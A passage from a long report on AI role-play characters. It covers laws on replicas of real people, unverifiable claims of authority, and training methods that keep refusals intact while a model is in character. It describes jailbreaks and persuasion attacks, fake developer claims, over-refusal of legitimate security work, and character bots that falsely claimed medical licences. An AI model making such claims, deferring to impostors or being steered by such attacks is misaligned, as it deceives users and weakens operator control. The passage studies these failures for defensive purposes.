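Newer laws on digital replicas are often narrower, because they define a replica by how it looks or sounds. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that senators reintroduced in 2025, covers highly realistic imitations of a person's voice or visual likeness. California's 2024 law on replicas of dead personalities, AB 1836, has the same limit and applies to recordings and audiovisual works, so neither would cover Expert Review. The EU's AI Act likewise defines a deepfake as image, audio or video, so a text persona falls under its general duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. That duty protects the user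 but gives the person portrayed no say. Defamation law may help when an invented statement damages someone's reputation, but usually only if readers could take it as fact.

### Why a model can't simply check

A list of blocked names can miss altered spellings. One of the characters NBC found was called "Taylor Swif", had a picture of a brunette with a guitar, and introduced itself as Taylor Swift. It exchanged over 2,000 messages with users before Meta removed it. Character.AI had the same problem when it removed characters from films and books. TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* found that Harry Potter had mostly gone but "Harold Putter" was still there.

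A list of blocked names will miss a user who leaves the name out and describes the person by their songs, marriages and home town, though a language model will often recognise who is meant. The list also blocks the wrong people. Michael Jordan is the name of a basketball player, but also of a well-known machine learning researcher and thousands of other men.

A model can't recognize private people, so if a user asks for "Daniel, a dental nurse from Leeds who left me in March", it can't determine whether Daniel is real or invented. Details such as pasted messages to imitate or a real address suggest a real person, but a novelist might supply similar ones.

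Consent is even harder to establish, because a user can write "She said it was fine" whether or not it is true. Proof has to come from outside the conversation, for example from an operator that has checked the person's identity and recorded their agreement. Review before publication catches only some cases. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) describes a review queue for characters that creators share with friends or the public, but a character set to "Only Me", as a private imitation of an ex probably would be, doesn't have to go through publication.

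### The missing measurement

There seems to be no published test of how often models accept or refuse personas of real people across the uses above. Personascope, which a later section covers, has results on one historical dictator. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) comes fairly close. It measures how often 16 models refuse tasks after taking on a persona, and counts being unable to adopt the persona as one reason for refusing. But its personas are demographic types, such as a person of a given religion, and its tasks are text classification. It also detects refusals by looking for openings such as "I cannot", so it would miss a model that accepts the role and then declines in character.

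A useful test would have a model play the same scene as a living celebrity, a private person, someone long dead and an invented character, with and without evidence of consent. If the model refuses to flirt as Taylor Swift, only its response as the invented character can show whether it refuses because she is a real person or would refuse to flirt as anyone.

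## What should happen when a user, or the character, claims authority?

A user can't prove in a chat that they are a nurse, a police officer or the app's developer. Some people who make such claims are telling the truth, and others hope that a title will get the character to drop a limit. Sometimes the character claims authority, as when a psychiatrist character in a companion app tells a depressed user that she holds a medical licence.

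### How models learn to rank instructions

Models have to be trained to follow OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rankings of authority. Chat software labels each piece of text with its source. OpenAI's labels follow its written ranking of system, developer and user, and add tool at the bottom for results from other software, such as a web search.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn this ranking into a precise rule. The model starts with every possible reply and works down the ranks. At each rank it keeps only the replies that the source's instructions allow. If that would leave no reply at all, it ignores those instructions:

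Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Cᵢ is the set of replies that source i allows, and Bᵢ is the set that remains. Suppose Captain Marr's operator has ruled out any knowledge of electricity. A user's request for a sea shanty narrows the remaining replies to shanties. A request to explain a phone charger leaves no replies, so the model ignores it. If the user makes both requests in one message, the formula, taken literally, rejects the shanty too. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reject only the conflicting part of a message and still help with the rest.

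Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on exercises that a short program could grade. Each exercise had a higher-ranking instruction, such as a ban on revealing a PIN, and a second model tried one lower-ranking message after another to find one that made GPT-5-Mini break it. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward for replies that obeyed the instruction. In some exercises the instruction allowed what the user wanted, and a refusal counted as a failure.

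Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The trained model was also better at resisting fake system messages, in which a user's text imitates a higher-ranking source. In the hardest test, 127 paid workers could revise their attacks and earned bounties for succeeding. They got the original model to break its instructions in 36.2% of tasks and the trained model in 11.7%, although they averaged more attempts per task on the trained model (52) than on the original (33). When the same model also checked each reply for violations, the rate fell to 7.1%.

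The training had some drawbacks. Without the exercises that penalised refusal, the model would have averaged 83.1% on harmless requests instead of 95.0%. Even with them, training slightly lowered its score on a measure of the reply style users prefer, which could matter to an operator selling characters. Guo and colleagues also left out anything a program couldn't grade, and many persona limits depend on judgment. In the test closest to role-play, where a tutor may give hints but not the answer, the model improved from 96% to 99%.

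The source labels may also influence models less than they should. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), models infer who is speaking largely from a text's style and position. In the model's activations, unlabelled text at the start of a conversation resembled a system message more than later text with the system label did. This could explain why swapping the contents of the system and user messages often leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. A user's text may therefore gain influence just by looking official.

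### Why text in a chat can't prove identity

The ranking applies to a message's source, not its author, so a user message has a user's rank even if the operator's chief executive typed it. Anyone can write "I am the developer", and inside knowledge of the app proves little, because details leak and people guess. The real developer also has little reason to ask Marr to change, since they can edit the system prompt.

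In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), every system tested rejected a bare claim to be its developer, but some could be led over a longer conversation to treat a user as verified without real evidence. The paper distinguishes this error from granting extra access, because a model can misidentify a user and still give them only the access they should have. Limits that apply equally to everyone are therefore more reliable than limits that depend on the user's identity.

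Proof of authority has to come from the software around the model. An operator knows which account a user signed in to, and can attach permissions to that account and pass them to the model in the system prompt. Without this information, a model can mistake an impostor for someone with authority, as happened in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). An AI agent on the chat platform Discord caught someone using its owner's name by checking the permanent account ID, but in a different channel it accepted the same copied name and began carrying out requests that only the owner should make. The researchers suggest putting the owner's account ID in the agent's instructions.

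*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives such permissions their own rank, in per-user settings that sit below the operator's system prompt and above the user's messages. An operator could record there that an account belongs to a nurse. Most models haven't learned so many ranks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the usual number is below five and that it is unclear whether models can generalise to many more. Until they can, an operator can write the permission into the system prompt for that user's conversations.

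### Authority as persuasion

A model may also defer to status without accepting any credential. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven classic persuasion techniques on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in 126,000 conversations requesting help making six regulated substances. It compared each technique with a control prompt of similar length and tone. Across all seven techniques, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Authority raised it from 25% to 35%, and an appeal to shared identity from 23% to 45%, though the researchers warn that these effect sizes depend heavily on wording. In their published example, the authority belongs to a figure in an imagined scene and not to the user, so the result is better evidence that models defer to status than that they believe users' claims about themselves.

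The effect was smaller in a medical setting. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, gave 20 models about 10 million multiple-choice decisions in which two of the four options were unsafe, such as treating a patient without consent. An order from a superior raised harmful choices from 14.3% to 16.0%. A one-sentence reminder to verify or escalate anything unsafe had a much larger effect, cutting the rate under orders to 9.6%. The exact levels are doubtful, because the paper's overall average without the reminder, 16.6%, is higher than its figure for any single condition. But orders from a superior produced the highest rate of harmful choices both in the invented cases and in those based on real hospital records.

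Other experiments conflict on whether rank matters. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that high-status speakers persuaded the small model Qwen 2.5 7B in 30.9% of dialogues, compared with 25.0% for low-status speakers. The gap was narrower in larger models. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models followed a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, and the strength of the authority behind it made no consistent difference. A casual remark from a few colleagues worked about as well as an order from executives. Models may be responding to any sign that others expect something of them, so training them to doubt titles would solve only part of the problem.

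### When a claim should change the answer

A model still has to decide how to respond to a claim it can't check. Suppose 100 people say they are nurses and ask the same question. Of these, 95 are honest, and each gains 1 unit of benefit from an answer. The other 5 are lying, and each uses the answer to do some harm.

| Harm per dishonest user | Total gain | Total harm | Net effect of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
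| 10 | 95 | 50 | +45 |
| 19 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | −405 |

The same claim can therefore justify answering one request but not another. A self-described nurse might get an explanation of how two common medicines interact, but not instructions for making a controlled drug. If an answer would give each honest user 1 unit of benefit and let each liar do 100 units of harm, answering is worthwhile only when fewer than 1 in 101 of the people making the claim are lying, and nothing in a chat can establish that.

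The harm of answering should include only what the answer adds, and repeating a warning printed on every packet adds almost none. The share of users who lie can also rise if word spreads that "I'm a nurse" unlocks answers. An adult who claims to be fourteen gets a more careful model, so that lie does far less damage than a fourteen-year-old's claim to be thirty.

These calculations leave out the operator's control over the character. A gentler Captain Marr harms nobody, but the operator's hold rule is useless if anyone can soften her by claiming to be the developer.

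### What distrust costs honest professionals

Many people who state their job are telling the truth, and a suspicious model fails to help them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned the user's authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove the authorisation, refusals fell to 13.7%, so harder tasks explain only a small part of the gap.

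The models date from 2024, and the overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 6% of requests mentioned authorisation. But if newer models behave the same way, they penalise users for mentioning it, and a dishonest user can do better by leaving the claim out. An unverified claim may deserve no extra trust, but it should count against the user only if liars make it more often than honest people do.

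The best reply to this objection is that operators and developers can grant permissions in advance. In Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI vets security professionals and then applies fewer classifier-based refusals to work such as malware analysis, but still blocks activities such as stealing credentials. According to an OpenAI help page for Daybreak, a related programme, an administrator must enable access for a user's profile or project, so a user can't get it by claiming authority in the chat. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants go through a government ID check. Since September 1, 2026, individual members have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device to keep access.

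Even an imperfect check can change the decision. Suppose it approves 90% of the honest users in the example and 10% of the liars, and each answer to a liar does 100 units of harm. Answering only approved users then gives 85.5 − 50 = +35.5, compared with −405 for answering everyone. Honest users who are turned away still lose out, as does anyone who needs help before the vetting is finished, but the model can still give them whatever would be safe to give a stranger.

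### Characters that claim a licence

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a character called Emilie. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the site described Emilie as a doctor of psychiatry and added, "You are her patient." A state investigator told the character that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess if medication might help, she said this was within her remit as a doctor. She also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with her about 45,500 times.

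Other services have had the same problem. In April 2025, a 404 Media reporter found that most therapy characters they tried on Meta's AI Studio listed licence numbers and degrees when pressed. For *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, White (2026) tested ten popular companion and role-play services, and characters on five of them gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini didn't claim to be licensed under the same circumstances. A character on Replika, one of the five, at first said it couldn't give advice and suggested a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, so assigning the role was enough to override its sensible initial refusal.

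The companies told White that their products are for entertainment. Kindroid, another of the five, explained that a character set up as a physician makes up a licence number as it would any other detail, and can't look anything up in the state's register. That is a fair description of how the model works, but careful users ask for a licence number when deciding whether to trust medical advice, and an invented number makes that check useless.

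### Where the story ends and advice begins

Captain Marr's ship could have a surgeon with a diploma from a college that doesn't exist. He can boast about it, amputate a gunner's leg and give the cabin boy a foul medicine, because nobody will use these treatments in real life. But if the user writes that their own chest has hurt since lunch and asks the surgeon what to take, the exit rule applies. The model should say that it is an AI and not a doctor, and direct the user to urgent medical help.

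The most useful sign is whether the symptoms under discussion belong to the user or to the character the user is playing. Emilie's description made the user her patient, so a message about feeling empty could describe either one. An operator can reduce the confusion by giving the user another role, such as a colleague on the ward. A claim about a real licensing board is another warning sign, since a story rarely needs a credential that someone could look up. In the system prompt, the operator can forbid such claims and instruct the model to leave the role when a user sincerely asks whether it is a doctor.

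Many services rely on disclaimers instead. Character.AI displays a prominent label warning that everything its characters say is fiction, while other services put similar warnings in their terms of service. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that she isn't convinced these warnings get through to users, who often bring their symptoms to AI models as they would to a search engine. This is one expert's opinion, and nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether a disclaimer changes how people act on a doctor character's advice, or how much a claimed licence increases their trust.

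A character can contradict its own label, as with the Taylor Swift parodies. Emilie did so when the investigator asked directly about her credentials. A plain correction from the model at that point would probably help more than the label. The advice can also be wrong. In a study Kraschnewski co-wrote, physicians judged common models' diagnoses accurate about 76% of the time.

### What the law covers

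Pennsylvania's case rests on its Medical Practice Act, which forbids practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence. The state doesn't need to show that anyone was injured. It wants a court order to stop the conduct. Governor Shapiro's administration calls the suit the first enforcement action of its kind announced by a US governor. Legislators presumably had human impostors in mind when they wrote the law, so a court would have to decide whether a company practises medicine when a character on its site claims to be a doctor.

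Some states have passed laws specifically for chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These bans can go further than a ban on false credentials, because they can cover a chatbot that offers therapy while admitting it is software. Health Law Advisor reports that some states can also discipline companies whose chatbots practise medicine or impersonate a human practitioner.

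According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the attorneys general in the bankruptcy case want any buyer to remove characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys. Under a narrow reading of "hold themselves out", a buyer would remove Emilie but keep Dr Watson, who treats patients only in the story. A buyer who wanted to avoid any risk might delete every doctor character on the site.

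CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit, reported in September 2026, alleging that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. If courts accept that argument, a company could be liable for its model's advice even when no character claims to be a doctor.

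## Can training make a model keep its limits while in character?

An operator can write limits into a system prompt, but the prompt is only text, and the user's messages can counteract it. Training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds, so a limit learned in training doesn't depend on the operator including it in the prompt. Training can also weaken limits by accident, for example when an operator trains a model to play a character more convincingly.

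### What role-play training does to refusals

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much role-play training unintentionally weakens refusals by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, a small open model, into 95 separate characters. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, in this case questions answered in the character's voice. Of 520 harmful requests, the original model refused 98.5% and the characters refused 74.8% on average, so the number not refused rose from about 8 to about 131.

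Operators have a reason to fine-tune anyway. Zhao and colleagues scored role-play by how closely the wording of replies matched reference answers. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 19.6 to 27.3, while putting the character's profile in the system prompt raised it only to 21.5.

The losses were much larger for villains. After fine-tuning, Freddy Krueger, the killer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests and Gaston 44.7%, compared with 88.9% for Stephen Hawking and 94.0% for a character called Queen Catherine. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues attribute the risk to combining a villain with a dangerous question, which they call risk coupling.

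Some of the villains' failures may be less serious than they look. An LLM judge checked only whether each reply explicitly rejected the question, so a villain who jokes without revealing anything counts as a failure. For example, when a user asks what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink, one fine-tuned Gaston boasts that no one drinks like Gaston, which is a terrible answer but not an instruction. By contrast, a version of Hawking trained with a rival safety method gave a numbered outline for making bullets.

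### Holding the model back on risky examples

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose is called SaRFT, short for safety-aware role-play fine-tuning. It starts from earlier findings that some training examples weaken refusals even when nothing in them looks harmful. To find these examples, the researchers run the original model in three ways: with no system prompt, with the character's profile, and with the profile plus instructions to ignore morals and the law. Each training example has a question x and an answer y, and gets two scores:

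s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and "ref" is the model with no system prompt. A positive score means the added prompt made the answer more likely.

If an answer has a role score of 0.4 and an unsafe score of 0.7, the character's profile raises its probability to about 1.5 times the reference probability (e^0.4), and the profile with the unsafe instructions raises it to about twice the reference probability (e^0.7). SaRFT puts the example in the risky group because the unsafe score is higher. Both scores use the same reference probability, which cancels out when they are compared, so SaRFT is effectively testing whether adding the unsafe instructions to the profile makes the answer more likely.

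Training then minimises a total penalty:

L = L_CE + λ · L_KL

The first part, cross-entropy, is the ordinary penalty for failing to reproduce the training answers, and it covers every example. The second part covers only the risky group:

L_KL = Σ p_θ(y | x) · log [p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

This is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities (p_θ) have moved from the original's (p_ref). It is zero if they haven't moved, and λ sets how heavily any movement is penalised. The model still learns from risky examples, but the penalty keeps it closer to its original behaviour on them. About 41% of Gaston's examples were in the risky group, compared with 20% of Hawking's.

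The next table gives average refusal of harmful requests over ten characters, with the role-play score in brackets.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% (21.5) | 73.0% (26.6) | 87.1% (26.9) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.3% (18.8) | 81.3% (26.4) | 92.0% (26.3) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% (19.9) | 91.4% (28.6) | 95.2% (28.7) |

SaRFT recovered between 56% and 82% of the refusals lost to ordinary fine-tuning, with almost no drop in the role-play score. Against jailbreaks, ordinary fine-tuning cut Llama's average refusal rate from 78.8% to 46.1%, and SaRFT brought it back only to 62.5%.

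For refusals, the selection step seems to matter less than the penalty. When the researchers applied the same penalty to randomly chosen examples, Llama still refused 82.9% of harmful requests. About 10 points of SaRFT's 14-point gain on Llama come from the penalty itself, and about 4 from choosing which examples to penalize. Applying the penalty only to examples that SaRFT considered safe worked about as well as random choice. However, SaRFT's selection protected the role-play score, which fell to 25.6 with random examples.

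An operator could also get part of the benefit with LoRA, a common technique that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. With ordinary LoRA training, Llama refused 83.3% of harmful requests and scored 27.6 on role-play, beating ordinary full fine-tuning on both measures. Adding SaRFT raised refusal to 93.6% but lowered the role-play score to 26.4, so making a model safer this way can weaken its role-play.

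Zhao and colleagues tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters. They set λ separately for each character, which would be a burden for a platform with thousands of characters. They also didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so SaRFT's effect on over-refusal is unknown.

### Refusals that the character would give

SaRFT is designed to preserve the refusals a model already has, which are usually in the Assistant's voice. MD-Shield, the defence from Qin and colleagues, instead trains the model to refuse as the character would. It is meant to counter an argument they repeatedly found in reasoning traces, that a model must comply to stay true to its role.

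The method teaches the model to sort each request into one of four types while it reasons:

- Real-world actionable requests would work outside the story, as Captain Marr's explosive would. The model refuses in character.
- Soft harm covers requests such as a defamatory letter. The character declines and proposes something better.
- Dual-use requests have both harmless and harmful uses.
- Fictional-only requests, such as a spell in a fantasy world, have no use outside the story, so the model goes ahead.

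Qin and colleagues describe no particular response to dual-use requests, though many of the hard cases probably belong there.

The researchers made training examples by collecting scenes in which the model had complied with a harmful request, then using GPT-4 to rewrite its answers. Each new answer begins with an inner monologue in which the model admits that the character would want to help, checks whether the result would be usable in the real world, and rejects loyalty to the role as a reason to comply. The model then refuses without mentioning AI or safety policies. For example, a thief might cite professional pride, or a villain might say the crime is beneath him. When asked for a defamatory letter, the fantasy assassin Celaena Sardothien rejects slander and suggests confronting the person with evidence.

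The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 180 of these examples, mixed with some harmless role-play. They compared it with STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, two models of the same size. Other teams had trained those models to reason about safety in general, on about 1,000 and 15,000 examples respectively. The table gives attack success rates, with persona fidelity out of 1 in brackets.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | MD-Shield | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 |
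|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes, familiar characters | 25.8% (0.95) | 8.6% (0.98) | 10.9% (0.96) | 5.0% (0.93) |
| New characters | 7.8% (0.97) | 4.4% (0.94) | 3.3% (0.96) | 3.3% (0.94) |
| Role-play part of SORRY-Bench | 6.6% (0.92) | 2.3% (0.91) | 2.7% (0.43) | 5.2% (0.70) |

MD-Shield cut harmful answers by two thirds for characters seen in training, but the result for new characters is much weaker. Qin and colleagues kept 16 characters out of training and tested each with five requests. Harmful answers fell from 7.8% to 4.4%, a difference of about three answers out of about 80. Both general safety models did slightly better than MD-Shield on these new characters, and STAR-1 also stayed in character slightly better.

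The untrained model's rates are puzzling too. In the main MD-Trace experiment, Qwen3-8B answered an average of 46% of harmful requests across the four moral levels, yet here it answered 25.8% with familiar characters and 7.8% with new ones. The new characters may have been an easy set.

SORRY-Bench, a separate safety test, provides the best evidence for in-character refusal. STAR-1 and MD-Shield refused about equally often, but STAR-1's fidelity score was less than half of MD-Shield's because it gave generic refusals. All these tests measured resistance to harmful requests, so they don't show whether MD-Shield goes ahead with the fictional spell. They also didn't test whether it keeps its limits when a user returns to the same request over a long conversation.

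### When an in-character refusal is the wrong one

A character can refuse to give dangerous information and still respond badly. *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* (Liao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for an undetectable poison to make an enemy suffer. Freddy Krueger mocks the idea and tells the user to use claws. D'Artagnan, the hero of *The Three Musketeers*, calls poison a coward's weapon and says a musketeer settles disputes with steel. The paper presents both replies as safe and in character, and neither contains a recipe. But both recommend another kind of violence, and neither discourages a user who has a real enemy in mind from attacking that person.

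An in-character refusal is fine when the only danger is the information itself. If the user may be about to hurt themselves or someone else, the model should leave the role, because the user needs a sincere response and can't get one from a villain. The model should also leave the role for the user with chest pain. If it answers as a ship's surgeon who knows nothing of hearts, it avoids giving bad advice but also fails to tell the user to call an ambulance.

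A player can also mistake an in-character refusal for an obstacle in the plot. If the poisoner won't share her secrets, the player may reasonably try to bribe her, and the model then has to keep refusing. If the Assistant instead steps out of character and refuses in one plain sentence, that settles the matter and the scene can resume.

MD-Shield's examples forbid any mention of being an AI, which is reasonable when a user asks about an explosive but wrong when a user is in crisis. A model trained on many such examples might learn never to leave the role. Qin and colleagues didn't test for this. Adding training examples in which the model leaves the role when it should would be an obvious precaution.

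*RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models follow their role specifications, includes a game villain who must stay menacing and never acknowledge being in a game, but must de-escalate immediately when the player gives an explicit real-world safety signal, such as the safeword "lantern". When a player uses the safeword, the model doesn't have to guess whether to de-escalate, but someone in real distress may not remember it, so the model still has to recognise other signs.

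### Training a character in from the start

Developers also train the default character. AI companies call this character training and use it to instill traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness in the Assistant persona. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training* and used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on 11 personas each, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones.

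For each persona, the researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character, while the smaller model being trained answered the same prompts normally. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the smaller model more likely to give the in-character answer and less likely to give its own.

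In the last stage, the newly trained model wrote 10,000 texts, such as letters to an earlier version of itself and diary entries about its values, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it on all of these to fill in details about its character that ten statements leave out.

Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly the personas held by adding instructions to stop role-playing and answer naturally. A separate classifier then predicted the persona from the reply. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Full character training gave the best average result across the three models, ahead of DPO alone.

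In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in its ordinary voice, and the trained model then answered a request to say more. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after the full training for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. The ordinary first reply shifted the models trained with DPO alone back towards the Assistant persona, much as recipes and itineraries did with Gaston and Lestat in the hundred-round conversations.

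An LLM judge also rated the trained models more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma.

These tests measure style and personality, not whether the model refuses harmful requests. In one encouraging example, a user asks several Llama personas where to buy steroids. The sarcastic one teases the user about becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and the caring one suggests healthier approaches, but neither names a seller. Maiya and colleagues didn't run a standard set of harmful requests to see whether this is typical.

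A persona that survives an instruction to drop it isn't always desirable. The test counts giving up the role as a failure, but a user who writes "stop role-playing" may sincerely want to leave the story. A lingering poetic tone is harmless, but a companion that keeps professing love after such a request would break an exit rule. Character training also works on bad characters, so the safety of a durable character depends on the constitution used to train it. The malicious persona was subtler than the cartoonish villains in earlier research. When a user complained about a husband, it gently encouraged the user to see the marriage as suffocating.

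### Rewarding a model for staying consistent

Long conversations need a different kind of training, because a model's replies can each sound right and still contradict one another. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) covers three kinds of simulated people that other AI systems can practise with: a patient in therapy, a student and a casual conversation partner. A simulated patient with depression is useless for training a therapist if her symptoms disappear after one kind remark.

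The researchers had already tried careful prompting. They reminded the model of its role at every step and regenerated replies when it forgot who it was, but it still drifted. They therefore defined three measures of consistency, each scored by an LLM judge:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the character's lines that fit the persona description.
- Line-to-line consistency compares each line with everything the character said before.
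- Q&A consistency compares answers to set questions, worked out from the conversation so far, with answers taken from the description.

The second measure has a strict formula:

C = [1 / (T − 1)] · Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ)

T is the number of lines, and the sum runs from the second line to the last. J is 1 if line t agrees with an earlier line i, and 0 if it doesn't. Because the formula takes the minimum, a line scores 0 if it contradicts any earlier line. If a patient speaks ten lines and only the eighth contradicts an earlier one, the score is 8/9, or about 0.89.

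Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model after each turn according to one of these scores, taking the whole conversation into account. Abdulhai and colleagues report that this cut inconsistency by more than 55%. If 20% of a patient's lines had clashed with her description before training, fewer than 9% would clash afterwards. An LLM judge supplied both the reward and the final score, so part of the gain could come from the model learning what the judge scores highly, although the researchers checked their measures against human ratings.

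For a companion or game character, this method trains only the hold rule. A reward for consistency doesn't measure whether replies stay within content limits, and it could make the loyalty argument in Qin and colleagues' traces more persuasive. The line-to-line score could also penalise a character who changes for good reasons, such as Captain Marr softening after fifty scenes. An operator using this method would need to add a reward for safe replies and a description of how the character is allowed to change.

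### Values that survive a bad role

The closest evidence on whether beneficial training holds up under a harmful persona comes from health advice. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) trained a model for beneficial traits, then gave it and an ordinary model a persona that steered them towards misleading medical guidance. Across five health and mental health tests, the ordinary model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, a loss of nearly two thirds. The trained model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.336, a loss of about a quarter. Both models responded about equally to a persona that encouraged careful advice, so the training didn't simply make the model ignore personas.

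Exposure to bad personas during training doesn't seem to be enough to make a model keep its limits while in character. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with rewards for moral reasoning and placed a hostile persona before a quarter of the exercises. This reduced the average damage from such personas 5.8-fold. The tests included Varys and Cersei, two schemers from *Game of Thrones* who were kept out of training. Random rewards with the same exposure to personas gave no comparable protection. But the reward barely rose during the successful training, so it isn't clear what the model learned.

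Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, build the goal into the training objective. They argue that a persona may change how a model writes but shouldn't change whether it answers a harmful request. For a persona p and a harmful request q, the chance of a safe reply should therefore be about the same with and without the persona:

π(safe reply | p, q) ≈ π(safe reply | q)

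For harmful requests, the method compares the model's replies in character with its replies as the Assistant, and uses KL divergence to penalise the difference. It holds the Assistant's replies fixed, so the model can't lower the penalty by becoming equally unsafe in both roles. SaRFT instead keeps a model close to its earlier version on selected role-play examples. The method also uses DPO on pairs of safe and harmful replies, and ordinary training on harmless tasks to limit over-refusal. In tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found that it greatly reduced attack success and preserved general ability.

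The approach has two weaknesses in principle. First, the Assistant's refusals are a poor standard if the Assistant doesn't refuse reliably. Most models in MD-Trace were safer when playing a moral paragon than with no character, so copying the Assistant would make that character less safe. Second, the penalty applies to the whole reply, including its wording, so whenever the character refuses, it is pushed towards the Assistant's voice and the generic refusals that MD-Shield tries to avoid.

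### Learning from failures without training

Most operators can't retrain the strongest commercial models because the companies don't release the weights. Liao and colleagues' method, DASE, improves the text in the prompt without changing the weights. One model writes requests that exploit a character's personality, and another answers in character. A judge passes a reply only if it is both safe and true to the role. After each failure, the system adds or revises a written rule and stores a corrected reply as an example.

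The resulting collection has general safety rules, rules for each character and sample replies. For each user message, the system adds the relevant items to the prompt. The character rules require Freddy Krueger to refuse with mockery and D'Artagnan to refuse on grounds of honour.

| Model | Role-play score | Refusal of plain harmful requests | Refusal of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6 | 96.1% | 62.5% |
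| Kimi-K2 with DASE | 35.4 | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.4 | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with DASE | 35.6 | 97.8% | 84.0% |

The sample replies account for most of the gain in role-play, since Kimi-K2's score dropped to 26.5 without them. Most of the gain against jailbreaks comes from the attacking model, and the same system reached only 66.1% without it. Rules developed with one model also helped the other, so an operator who switched models could reuse much of the work.

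However, the jailbreak results provide little evidence about role-play, because both attacks in the table disguise a request in a cipher or in computer code. The more relevant test used 100 requests that the system's own attacker wrote after 1,000 rounds of practice against characters. The model refused 62% of them without protection and 76% with the fully developed rules, a real improvement that still let about a quarter of the requests through.

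Liao and colleagues conclude that DASE beats SaRFT, but they used Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, for DASE and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for SaRFT. Even without any protection, Kimi-K2 had higher average refusal rates than all three SaRFT models on both kinds of request. The comparison therefore mostly reflects the difference between the models.

Both prompts and training benefit from an adversary that keeps improving. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning for role-play uses a fixed set of scenarios. Its method instead keeps rewriting character profiles and dialogues to make them hard for the current model.

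### Does training hold better than prompting?

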